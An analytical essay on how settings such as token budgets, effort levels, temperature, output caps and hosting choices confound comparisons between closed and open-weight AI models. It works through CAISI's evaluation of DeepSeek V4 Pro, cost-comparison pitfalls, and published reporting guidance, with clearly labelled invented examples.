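The limit stated in a model's instructions can affect its score even when the model stops early. On a storm-surge forecasting task in the engineering benchmark *OWE-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.466 when told it had four hours and 0.535 when told it had eight.

One way to save money is to start with a small token budget and rerun only the attempts that exhaust it. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a cybersecurity evaluation of 26 models, did this for ten of them, on the grounds that a higher limit can't alter an attempt that has already finished. That is true, but rerunning the other attempts from scratch may inflate the success rate. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task finish early and succeed, while the other half run long and fail, so its true success rate with a large budget is 50%. If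 the evaluator reruns every long attempt once, half of the reruns will finish early and succeed, and the recorded rate will be 75%. Continuing the interrupted attempts from where they stopped would avoid this.

### What evaluators have cut

Wang, Li and colleagues tested 15 models on *DRYLAB-Bench*, a biosecurity benchmark (October 2026), and describe the use of low reasoning effort as a "deliberate cost-and-controllability choice". In pilot runs at higher effort, several models took minutes per call, which would have made the full set of runs impractical and made the agents harder to steer within the four rounds allowed.

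The saving did not apply equally to all 15 models. The appendix states that effort was low in every experiment, but it lists that setting for only twelve models. The other three, all Claude models, had no effort setting and presumably ran at their defaults, which for Opus 4.8 means high effort with reasoning off.

Wang and colleagues also used different temperature settings, sending 0.3 to ten models, 1.0 to Kimi K3, and none to GPT-6 Astra or the Claude models. They call these remaining differences "a documented confound". Some models may not have run at the temperature they were sent. OpenAI's GPT-5 family rejects a temperature setting, so intermediate software may have dropped the 0.3 for the three GPT-5.6 models.

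Even if all 15 models had run at low effort, the gaps between them could have differed from those at higher effort. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 changed with the effort setting.

Other evaluators have left out the most expensive model. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the more expensive Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, because running Opus would have cost an estimated $20,000. For comparison, all 242 of the project's agent runs in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cost about $46,000 in total. Leaving out Opus does not affect any other model's score, but it can distort a comparison between the best closed model and the best open one.

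Open-weight models can also be too expensive to test. Bahuguna tried to add three open-weight reasoning models to a small study, using a host that charged by the token. The host didn't offer QwQ-32B at a per-token price. MiniMax-M2.7 answered in only 65% of cases with a cap of 16,384 tokens, and Qwen3.5-9B answered in none with a cap of 4,096. Larger caps would have exceeded the study's budget. Bahuguna points out that an evaluator could download all three models, and that long responses would then take more time but add no token charges.

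Evaluators can afford to run every model the same number of times when runs are short. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran every model five times on each of 70 physics problems, a number they say was limited by their resources. The average run cost $0.001 with Llama 4 Maverick and $1.005 with Claude Opus 4, so all 350 runs cost about $0.35 for Llama and $352 for Opus. By contrast, five runs of every model on AutoformBench would have cost over $600,000.

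### Cheaper hosts for the same weights

An evaluator can also save money on an open-weight model by choosing a cheaper host. *Token Arena* (2026) reports that 20 or more companies commonly host popular models such as GPT-OSS-120B, often in two or more versions each.

Some versions use lower numerical precision. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, but only 50 GB at 4 bits. Lower precision makes the model cheaper to run, but it also rounds the weights, which can change the model's answers. *Token Arena* reports that hosts don't always disclose such choices, which have measurable effects.

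Hosts may also set different output caps, which matters most for models that reason at length. A host may misconfigure the chat template, the format that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The model may then stop too soon, skip its reasoning or write tool calls that the software can't read.

Price alone is a poor guide to these problems. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts charged within 5% of the official price for popular models. Speed varied much more than price, and hosts also offered different context lengths (the amount of text the model can handle at once).

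Controlled experiments show how much software alone can change a model's results. Besides the spread in GSM8K scores between programs, Verma cites an 8.9-point difference in how often attempts to bypass a model's safety training succeeded, again with identical weights. Verma also found that changing only how a single program computed attention, one step in the model's calculations, altered the text of the response to between 39% and 55% of prompts.

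*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared programs running the same weights and found that accuracy often differed by several points. In many cases, the share of answers that changed was larger than the difference in accuracy, because some changes turned wrong answers into right ones. The models' ranking was the same in 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark. The study attributes this to the large gaps between the models it tested, so the choice of program matters most when two models are close.

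Experiments on a single machine can isolate a cause more easily than comparisons of commercial hosts. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) includes a test in which two programs share the same copy of a model in memory, so any difference must come from the software around it. Two commercial hosts may differ in hardware, precision and software at once. The effects of these differences could add up or partly cancel out, and an outside evaluator would see only the combined result.

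The model behind a host's interface can also change during an evaluation. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that OpenRouter's default settings could send one request to a host using 4-bit numbers and the next to one using 8-bit numbers. Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day the newer version was released, without changing the model's name in its interface. For runs in August 2026, the current version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) restricted its OpenRouter models to named hosts to prevent this kind of mixing.

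An evaluator can afford to check a cheap host against the developer's own service. The weights should be the same, so each task should be about as hard on one host as on the other, and most of the between-task variance cancels out. With the within-task variance of 0.10 used above, five runs of 200 tasks on each host would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 points. At an average of 10 cents per run, the check would cost $200.

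## What "equal conditions" can mean

An evaluator with enough money and a reliable host still has to decide what to hold equal. Two models with the same settings can reason at very different lengths, and the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts, so making conditions equal in one respect usually makes them unequal in another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says that evaluators should always score models in the same way, but that how far they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn.

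### Five policies

| Policy | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Identical settings for every model | How do the models compare under one fixed procedure? |
| The most restricted model's settings for every model | How would they compare if all had the tightest limits? |
| Equal tokens | Which model achieves more with the same number of tokens? |
| Equal money | Which model achieves more for the same sum at current prices? |
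| Each model as its developer recommends, or at its best | What can each model do when someone sets it up well? |

Identical settings suit an evaluator who wants to change only the model. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge biological hypotheses from published experiments. Both models got the same prompts, high effort and a budget of 24,000 tokens. Opus scored 0.752 and Sol 0.737 on ranking supported hypotheses above unsupported ones, where guessing scores 0.5. But neither model's probabilities were significantly more accurate than answering 50% every time. "High" may mean different things at the two companies, but that matters little for a weakness both models share. It would matter for a claim that Opus is the better judge, because its lead is only 0.015.

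If an interface fixes a setting, the evaluator can match it only by using the same value for every other model. OpenAI's models required a temperature of 1, so Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran every model at that temperature in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, a study first released in August 2025.

Under this policy, one model's restrictions set the conditions for all the others, so adding a restricted model to a comparison can change every score in it. The policy also affects models unevenly. In Li and colleagues' tests, going from low to high effort raised o3-mini's score by 6.8 points but Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's by only 0.35. If the tests had included a model that offered only low effort, matching it would have lowered o3-mini's score far more than Gemini's. The policy can't work if two interfaces fix the same setting at different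 values.

Giving every model the same token limit removes price from the comparison. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. Models' rankings can change with the token limit, but the open-weight models matched the same closed models when UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

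UK AISI also gave models up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. At advertised prices, such a run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each model got the same amount of money, $85 would buy one run with Opus or about 71 with DeepSeek, while $1.19 would buy Opus only about 1.4 million tokens. The extra runs would help DeepSeek only if it sometimes got past the step where it usually stops. Few evaluators strictly equalize spending limits, but FrontierMath Erdős did, allowing each model $300 per conjecture.

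The last policy gives each model the setup that suits it. IntegrityBench, a benchmark from August 2026, set no token budget and used each provider's own controls. Developers often go further when they test their own models. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on one benchmark in Anthropic's Claude Code, at maximum effort and with up to 128,000 new tokens, according to its model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026).

Following a developer's advice can noticeably change a model's scores. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used a prompt from Z.ai on its math tests. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower. An evaluator who gave every model the same generic prompt would have counted that loss as a weakness of the model. But following each developer's advice rewards developers who recommend long reasoning. A model at maximum effort may beat one at moderate effort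 because it reasoned longer, and readers can't tell this from the scores.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

Evaluators often combine these policies. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, CAISI (2026) used the developer's recommended settings, set equal token budgets on agent tasks and compared costs separately. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now calls it CAISSI.

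CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on cloud servers with NVIDIA processors instead of using DeepSeek's interface. It followed DeepSeek's recommendations for context length, output cap, temperature, top-p, system prompt and maximum thinking. It also kept the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, as DeepSeek advises. The closed models also ran at their highest effort levels (max for Claude Opus 4.6, xhigh for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini).

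An evaluator who runs a model itself can make mistakes that would not occur on the developer's own service. CAISI therefore checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. This check would reveal a serious fault, such as a broken chat template, but not a small one. With 198 questions and a score of 90%, the standard error is about 2 points, so an error that lowered the score by 3 points could easily go unnoticed. The check also can't show whether the model's tool calls work properly over a long task, because GPQA consists of separate questions.

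On the agent tasks, each model had the same budget of weighted tokens. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, which uses the same budgets, gives the formula:

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

New text therefore counts as a quarter of an output token when the model first reads it, and as a fiftieth each time the software sends it again. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens, reads 300,000 tokens of new text and receives 9.7 million tokens of resent text. That is 10.1 million tokens unweighted, but only 100,000 + 75,000 + 194,000 = 369,000 weighted tokens, which would fit within the 500,000 that CAISI allowed for SWE-bench Verified. The budget was 1 million for PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, and for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

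Weighting stops repeated input from using up nearly the whole budget, although repeated input still accounts for about half of it in this example. The weights resemble how companies charge for tokens, but they are the same for every model, so runs with the same weighted token count can cost different amounts. At the prices CAISI lists, and if the provider caches all the repeated text, this run would cost about $1.40 with GPT-5.4 mini and $1.01 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Weighting also doesn't correct for differences between tokenizers.

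### The eight-month lag

CAISI tested the models on nine benchmarks in five fields:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
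| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (math) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (math) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (math) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

*CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.*

To combine such results, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model i a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

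pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then converted the capabilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. DeepSeek's model was close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own report had put it roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

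Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that most of the gap comes from three benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The table supports this, since GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 33 to 39 points on those three and by at most 7 on the others. Some concentration is normal with this method, because benchmarks where every model scores near 100% do little to separate them. A task's contribution to the precision of a capability estimate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. This peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to 0.04 at 96%. But the lag then depends largely on which hard benchmarks are chosen. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results.

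Brand and Lambert also criticise CAISI for running agent tasks in a simple harness with a fixed token budget, when developers train their models to work in programs such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert would run each model in its preferred harness with prompts written for it, which is the fifth policy in the table above. CAISI says it used the same harness and budgets so that results would be comparable. It also says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, harness and token budget.

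A better harness would probably help both sides, since Opus 4.6 could also run in Claude Code. A fixed token budget could hurt DeepSeek more if DeepSeek needs more tokens. Nous Research found in 2025 that open-weight models generally used more, but the 2026 evidence is mixed. CAISI's report doesn't say how many runs exhausted the budget, so readers can't tell how much the limit mattered. The report lists budgets only for the two software tests and the hacking test, so the budget probably doesn't explain the 33-point gap on ARC-AGI-2.

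As a rough estimate, better settings would have to raise DeepSeek's score about 170 points above what CAISI measured to shorten its lag from eight months to five. This is based on the progress of the best US models, which went from about DeepSeek's level to GPT-5.5's in roughly eight months, a gain of 460 points, or about 58 a month. An extra 170 points means about 2.6 times the odds of solving a typical task, so DeepSeek's success rate on a task it solves 44% of the time would have to rise to about 67%. Better settings might achieve that on one benchmark, but they would need to do so across all five fields without also helping the closed models.

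Other measures show a different trend. CAISI found that the gap between US and Chinese models was growing. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, Artificial Analysis's index shows a fairly steady gap, and CAISI probably has its own political agenda. Brand and Lambert cite Epoch AI's index, which has put open models about three to seven months behind since DeepSeek-R1, but Lambert thinks the true gap is larger than Brand does.

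The suspicion of a political motive has some basis. When NIST announced CAISI's previous DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, it quoted the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". That evaluation found DeepSeek behind on both cost and performance. But in the 2026 evaluation, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was more cost efficient than US models of similar capability, an unlikely result if the agency simply wanted to make DeepSeek look bad.

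### What the cost comparison leaves out

CAISI compared DeepSeek's costs with those of one US model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding US models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI calculated these costs from the developers' list prices, so DeepSeek's figures aren't what CAISI paid to run the model on its own servers.

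DeepSeek's win is more impressive against a cheap rival than it would be against an expensive model such as GPT-5.5. But the price filter could have excluded a better rival, because Chen and colleagues found that a model with a higher list price can still cost less per task.

The comparison also covers only tasks that both models solved, so a model doesn't look expensive merely because it also solved harder ones. But this leaves out the cost of failed attempts, and how much is left out depends on the benchmark. On PUMaC, where the models scored 96% and 93%, both must have solved at least 89% of the problems. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, both scored 32%, so the comparison can cover at most about a third of the tasks. CAISI excluded PortBench entirely because the comparison method couldn't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

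Suppose two models each solve 32 of 100 tasks, and they have 25 of those in common.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost on the 25 tasks both solved | 10 cents | 15 cents |
| Average cost on the other 75 tasks | 60 cents | 20 cents |
| Total cost | $47.50 | $18.75 |
| Cost per correct answer | $1.48 | 59 cents |

On the tasks both solved, A is a third cheaper than B. Over the whole test, A costs two and a half times as much, because it keeps working on tasks it can't solve while B stops early. CAISI's figures are consistent with a similar reversal on the hacking test, but make one unlikely on PUMaC.

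UK AISI similarly used only tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at 28 cents. Only very expensive failures by DeepSeek would reverse a difference that large. CAISI's differences are much smaller, so the selection of tasks matters more there.

### Is a restriction part of the product?

Some people would object to any correction for an interface's limits. A company that buys access to a closed model also gets its output cap, fixed temperature and safety filters, so a corrected score would describe a product that nobody sells. On this view, the evaluator should test the product as sold and leave the developer to remove limits that hurt the score.

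Many published claims are about models rather than products. "Open models are eight months behind" is usually a claim about what developers know how to train. A warning that a model can help someone break into a network is about what the model could do if misused. A developer can quickly remove an output cap without changing the model's weights, so a score that depends on the cap is poor evidence for either claim.

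CAISI tests closed models with or without their public safeguards, depending on what it is measuring. For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 report, it used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the public versions' system-level safeguards, to reduce refusals and measure "maximal capabilities". For the safeguard and security tests in the same report, it used closed models as the public gets them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also compared Kimi K3 with closed models that had system-level safeguards switched off. Customers who repeat the hacking tests on the public versions of those closed models might therefore get lower scores.

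The notation S(M, D, c) makes the disagreement more precise. Let C be the set of settings that a particular user can obtain and afford. The score that matters to that user is the best one available within the set:

max S(M, D, c), over all c in C

People who treat a restriction as part of the product want C to contain only the settings available to customers. People making capability claims want a larger C, which might include settings available only to the developer, a government tester or someone who has stolen the weights. A model has to run under some settings to get a score, so a capability claim needs a stated limit on how much computation and help the model may have.

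Open-weight models blur the distinction. NVIDIA's output cap on Kimi K3 is part of NVIDIA's service, but customers can move to another host or run the weights themselves. For anyone with enough hardware, C includes almost any setting the model can handle. Users who have the weights can also remove safeguards.

### A model that would win with twice the cap

Suppose a closed model's interface allows up to 32,000 output tokens, while an open-weight model can use up to 64,000. The closed model's developer can also run its own model with a 64,000-token cap.

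| Output cap | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 70% | 66% |
| 64,000 tokens | 80%, but only the developer can run this | 74% |

A buyer whose work resembles the test should first check whether another type of request avoids the closed model's cap, as streaming would have done for Arkoudas and Batzoglou. If one allows 64,000 tokens, the buyer can get the 80% score and should choose the closed model. Otherwise, until the developer raises the cap, the buyer should compare the closed model's 70% with the open-weight model's 74% and choose the open-weight model if the costs are similar. The cap may matter less if the buyer's tasks are shorter than the test questions.

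Comparing the closed model's 70% with the open model's 74% misleads a scientist who wants to know which reasons better, because the caps differ. The closed model leads by 4 points when both are capped at 32,000 tokens, and would lead by 6 if both were capped at 64,000. Without the developer's help, the scientist can measure only the 4-point lead, which supports a claim about reasoning within 32,000 tokens but might not persist with more. If the cap truncated 20% of the closed model's responses and those responses scored zero, its score without a cap could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The scientist would then have to leave open which model is better at long reasoning. The developer could publish its own result at 64,000 tokens, but it has an interest in the outcome.

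A regulator who asks what a well-funded user could do should start from the settings that user could obtain. For the open-weight model, 74% is a minimum, because the user can raise the cap, adjust the prompts or train the model on similar tasks. For the closed model, the regulator needs to find out whether the developer gives some customers a higher cap, and whether users can get around the limit by asking the model to continue an unfinished answer. If either is true, 70% understates the risk. If the regulator also worries about theft of the weights, 80% is the more relevant figure, even if no customer can reach it.

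Money also changes the regulator's answer because a well-funded user can try many times. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, while the two most successful closed models completed it in six and seven. If Kimi's true success rate is 10% and the runs are independent, twelve runs would give it a 72% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single run of the best closed model. But one success in ten is weak evidence. The true rate could be as low as 0.3%, which would reduce the chance of at least one success in twelve runs to about 4%. Repeated attempts are also easier in the test than in a real attack, because The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

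## What an evaluation report should state and test

Evaluators often can't give a closed and an open-weight model the same settings, but they can record the settings each model had and measure how much some of the differences affect the results. Readers with different questions can then use the same results.

### What to record

An evaluator should give the host, the dates of the runs and the exact model name sent to the API. For an open-weight model, readers also need the version of the weights, their numerical precision and the software that ran them.

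For each setting, the evaluator should record the value requested and whether the interface accepted, ignored or refused it. *Audit Without Verification* (2026), a study of language models that check other models' work, does this for temperature. Its settings table lists a temperature for most models and "provider default" for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with a note that Sonnet 5 rejects the setting and GPT-5 doesn't accept it on the interface used. The researchers also disclose that they raised the output cap for these two models from 4,000 tokens to 6,000.

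Without a note that a setting was fixed, readers can't tell whether the researchers chose the default or had no alternative. The default's value may also be unknown. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of automated hacking, leaves most settings at their defaults and gives the number where the provider publishes one. Otherwise it marks the setting as unspecified, unsupported, deprecated or not applicable.

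An ignored setting produces no error, so an evaluator who hasn't compared outputs at two temperatures should write "accepted, effect not checked".

The results should include the tokens used, the share of truncated responses, the number of runs, the prices on the day of testing, and the total cost, including failed calls. This table shows a completed record for two invented models on an invented test of 200 math problems.

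| | Alder 3 (closed, invented) | Birch 2 (open-weight, invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | alder-3-2026-09-14 | birch-2, second release of the weights, 8-bit |
| Host | Developer's own interface | A named hosting company |
| Dates of runs | November 10–12, 2026 | November 10–14, 2026 |
| Temperature | Requested 0.6, refused; ran at an unknown default | Requested 0.6, accepted; effect checked |
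| Effort | Requested high, accepted | Requested high, accepted |
| Output cap | Requested 64,000, refused; ran at 32,000 | Requested 64,000, accepted |
| Runs per problem | 4, averaged | 4, averaged |
| Correct answers | 608 of 800 (76%) | 528 of 800 (66%) |
| Truncated, no answer | 48 of 800 (6%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Other missing answers or failed calls | 0 | 0 |
| Mean output tokens, reasoning included | 11,000 | 19,000 |
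| Mean input tokens | 500 | 500 |
| Price per million tokens (input, output) | $4, $20 | $0.60, $3 |
| Total cost | $177.60 | $45.84 |
| Cost per correct answer | 29 cents | 8.7 cents |

*All names and numbers are invented.*

Alder leads by 10 points, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 15.5 points. This interval uses the same variances as the earlier standard error and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' success rates. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the models' different output caps and possibly different temperatures could explain it.

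### Running the open model under the closed model's limits

The evaluator can't raise Alder's cap, but can lower Birch's to 32,000 tokens. Lowering it often requires no new runs. If the cap doesn't affect what Birch writes before reaching it, the evaluator can take the stored responses and mark as wrong every one that needed more than 32,000 tokens to reach its answer. Changing the temperature does require new runs.

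| Settings for Birch 2 | Birch 2's score | Alder 3's lead |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded (cap of 64,000, temperature 0.6) | 66% | 10 points |
| Cap of 32,000 | 60% | 16 points |
| Temperature 0.2 | 63% | 13 points |
| Temperature 1.0 | 65% | 11 points |
| Cap of 32,000 and temperature 1.0 | 59% | 17 points |

*All numbers are invented.*

Alder leads in every row, and the unequal caps made its lead look smaller. If the ranking had changed with the cap, as in the earlier example of a model that would win with twice the cap, the evaluator would need to report both gaps.

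The temperature effects are less certain. Even when the two scores are paired by problem, the change has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 1-point drop at a temperature of 1.0 could easily be chance, and so could the 3-point drop at 0.2.

Birch's change in score is the settings term defined earlier, so the test directly estimates the gap under Alder's limits. It gives only indirect evidence of how Alder would do without those limits. Birch gained 6 points when its cap doubled, but Alder might gain more or less. In Li and colleagues' tests, for example, o3-mini gained far more from higher effort than Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview did.

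Alder's own truncated responses are better evidence. They make up 6% of its total, so without a cap Alder would score between 76% and 82%, compared with 66% to 68% for Birch. These ranges don't overlap, so the caps can't explain Alder's lead if, as assumed earlier, they only cut responses off.

The effect of Alder's hidden temperature has no similar limit. The evaluator can say that Alder led Birch at each of three temperatures, but not how Alder would score at a different temperature.

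### Raising the cap, varying the budget and repeating runs

If the interface allows it, the evaluator should raise the token limit until the truncation rate is well below the gap between the models' scores. A truncation rate of 2% could reverse a 1-point lead but not a 10-point one.

Even a very high token cap may cut off some responses. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, ran the open-weight gpt-oss-20b 80 times on each of 186 competition math problems, with a cap of 81,920 tokens. At high reasoning effort, 16.12% of the responses reached the cap, while at low effort none did. A trial at low effort would therefore not have shown an evaluator that the cap was too low for some high-effort responses.

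If raising the cap for every model costs too much, the evaluator can raise it for those that ran out and check whether the conclusion changes. Dai and Fan did this in their counting study, which compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found a median difference of zero in how far they could count. Sixteen of the models had exhausted their output budget while reasoning. With four times the budget, these counted a median of about a dozen items further, but the median difference across all pairs rose only to one item. The conclusion therefore didn't depend much on the original budget, although for ten of the sixteen the larger budget still gave only a bound.

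Scores at several budgets show whether a ranking holds beyond a single cap or token limit. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a function of computation and comparing models over a wide range of matched budgets. They argue for including both large budgets, which show what a well-funded group could do, and small ones, which show what people with less money could do. A time limit or a cap on the number of turns can also make a curve level off, so a plateau doesn't always mean that more tokens would be useless.

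If an evaluator can't set the temperature, repeated runs show how much the score varies at the interface's temperature, but not what the average score would be at a different one.

A few runs may be enough to rank models that are far apart. Hariri and colleagues ran 20 model configurations 80 times on 120 math problems and compared the ranking from all 80 runs with rankings from fewer runs. The average rank correlation was 0.967 with one run and 0.992 with eight. They caution that these results describe their 20 configurations and may not hold for others. Two models with similar scores could still swap ranks.

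The report also has to say how it combined the runs. If a model solves question q with probability p_q on each independent attempt, the expected share of Q questions that it solves at least t times in k attempts is

S(k, t) = (1/Q) × Σ P(Binomial(k, p_q) ≥ t)

The model has to succeed at least once when t = 1 and every time when t = k. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the most accurate model in this part of the study, was right on 75.56% of single attempts. It solved 91.67% of the problems at least once in 80 attempts and 43.33% all 80 times. All three figures come from the same responses, so "accuracy over 80 runs" alone could refer to any of them.

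### What published guidance asks for

Hariri and colleagues define the system under evaluation to include the prompt, the sampling method, the rule for choosing among several answers, the stopping rule and the budget. They ask evaluators to report all of these, along with seeds, length limits and what the software does when no valid answer exists. The cost should cover every step, including discarded tokens and any model that helps choose the answer. The margin of error should account for every source of variation that the claim averages over. For example, resampling only the questions leaves out the variation between runs.

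They also ask evaluators to state the order of the sampling steps. Two programs with the same reported settings can sample differently if they apply temperature and top-p in a different order. Take the earlier example of three tokens, with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.8. A program that applies temperature first keeps only the most likely token, as before. A program that applies top-p first also keeps the second most likely token, which has a 16% chance of being sampled once the temperature is applied.

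Official guidance is broader but less technical. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, and invited comments until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends including confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark tested. It also lists cost control as a principle, since higher reasoning effort can raise scores.

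The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more specific about settings. It tells evaluators to:

- document and justify the temperature and top-p
- report the effort setting next to the results
- name the provider and any known details of how it runs the model
- state whether safeguards were on or off
- keep full logs, with the model version and the exact version of the test code

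The Network suggests starting with 2 to 5 questions for exploration, then using 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, to keep tuning separate from scoring. On a 200-problem test, a final set of 25% would have only 50 problems, which would double the standard error compared with scoring all 200.

Evaluators can justify a temperature only if they were able to choose it. If a model does not accept a temperature setting, the report should state that instead.

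The sources differ most on repeated runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the NIST draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who use five runs per task, want repetition to be a basic requirement because two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails different tasks each time. The International Network recommends several trials but lets evaluators weigh the number against their budget.

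Guidance also differs on what evaluators should publish. The NIST draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, while the Princeton researchers call it a prerequisite for judging the safety of agents. Canada's industry department (ISED) is more cautious in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It favours openness by default and wants evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, but advises them to withhold dangerous material and part of the test set. Neither exception justifies omitting the output cap or temperature, because these settings reveal nothing about the test questions.

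### How often evaluators comply

Most published results lack even the basic settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from 30 organisations. It grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked whether each reported the minimum needed to repeat the test.

| Missing item | Share of combinations |
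|---|---|
| Output cap | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| At least one required item | 96.5% |
| Plan and limits of the evaluation (agent benchmarks only) | 100% |

For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both developers and outside evaluators, the outside evaluators had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, while the developers had filled in none. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the data come largely from leaderboards and evaluation software, and a setting given only in a paper's appendix may count as missing.

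When reports omit evaluation settings, differences between their scores are hard to explain. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences are probably noise, since the threshold doesn't account for sample size, but readers can't tell which ones without the settings.

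Academic papers give more detail, but often leave out what matters most for reasoning models. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) examined 286 papers. About 70% gave at least one setting, but only 16% gave the exact model version. There were 131 mentions of temperature and 33 of an output limit. Many of these papers used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which don't reason at length, so leaving out the output limit did less harm than it would today.

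*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of thousands of academic evaluations, found that authors were much more likely to report whether reasoning was on in 2025 and 2026 than before. That is partly because reasoning controls first appeared only in late 2024. Many authors still wrote only that they had used "ChatGPT", without a version.

A missing detail can affect one side of a comparison more than the other. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave the original SWE-bench paper half marks for reporting its settings. The SWE-bench paper reported greedy decoding and one attempt per task, but not which program ran its open-weight model. For the closed models in the same paper, the models' developers chose that program.

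### How strong a claim the evidence supports

The claim that A is more capable than B needs very different evidence from the claim that A scored higher than B under these settings. The invented comparison supports the weaker claims in this table but not the stronger ones.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Supported here? |
|---|---|---|
| "Alder 3 scored 76% and Birch 2 scored 66% in November 2026." | A complete record | Yes |
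| "Alder 3 scored higher than Birch 2 under these settings, by more than chance would explain." | An interval for the gap that excludes zero | Yes |
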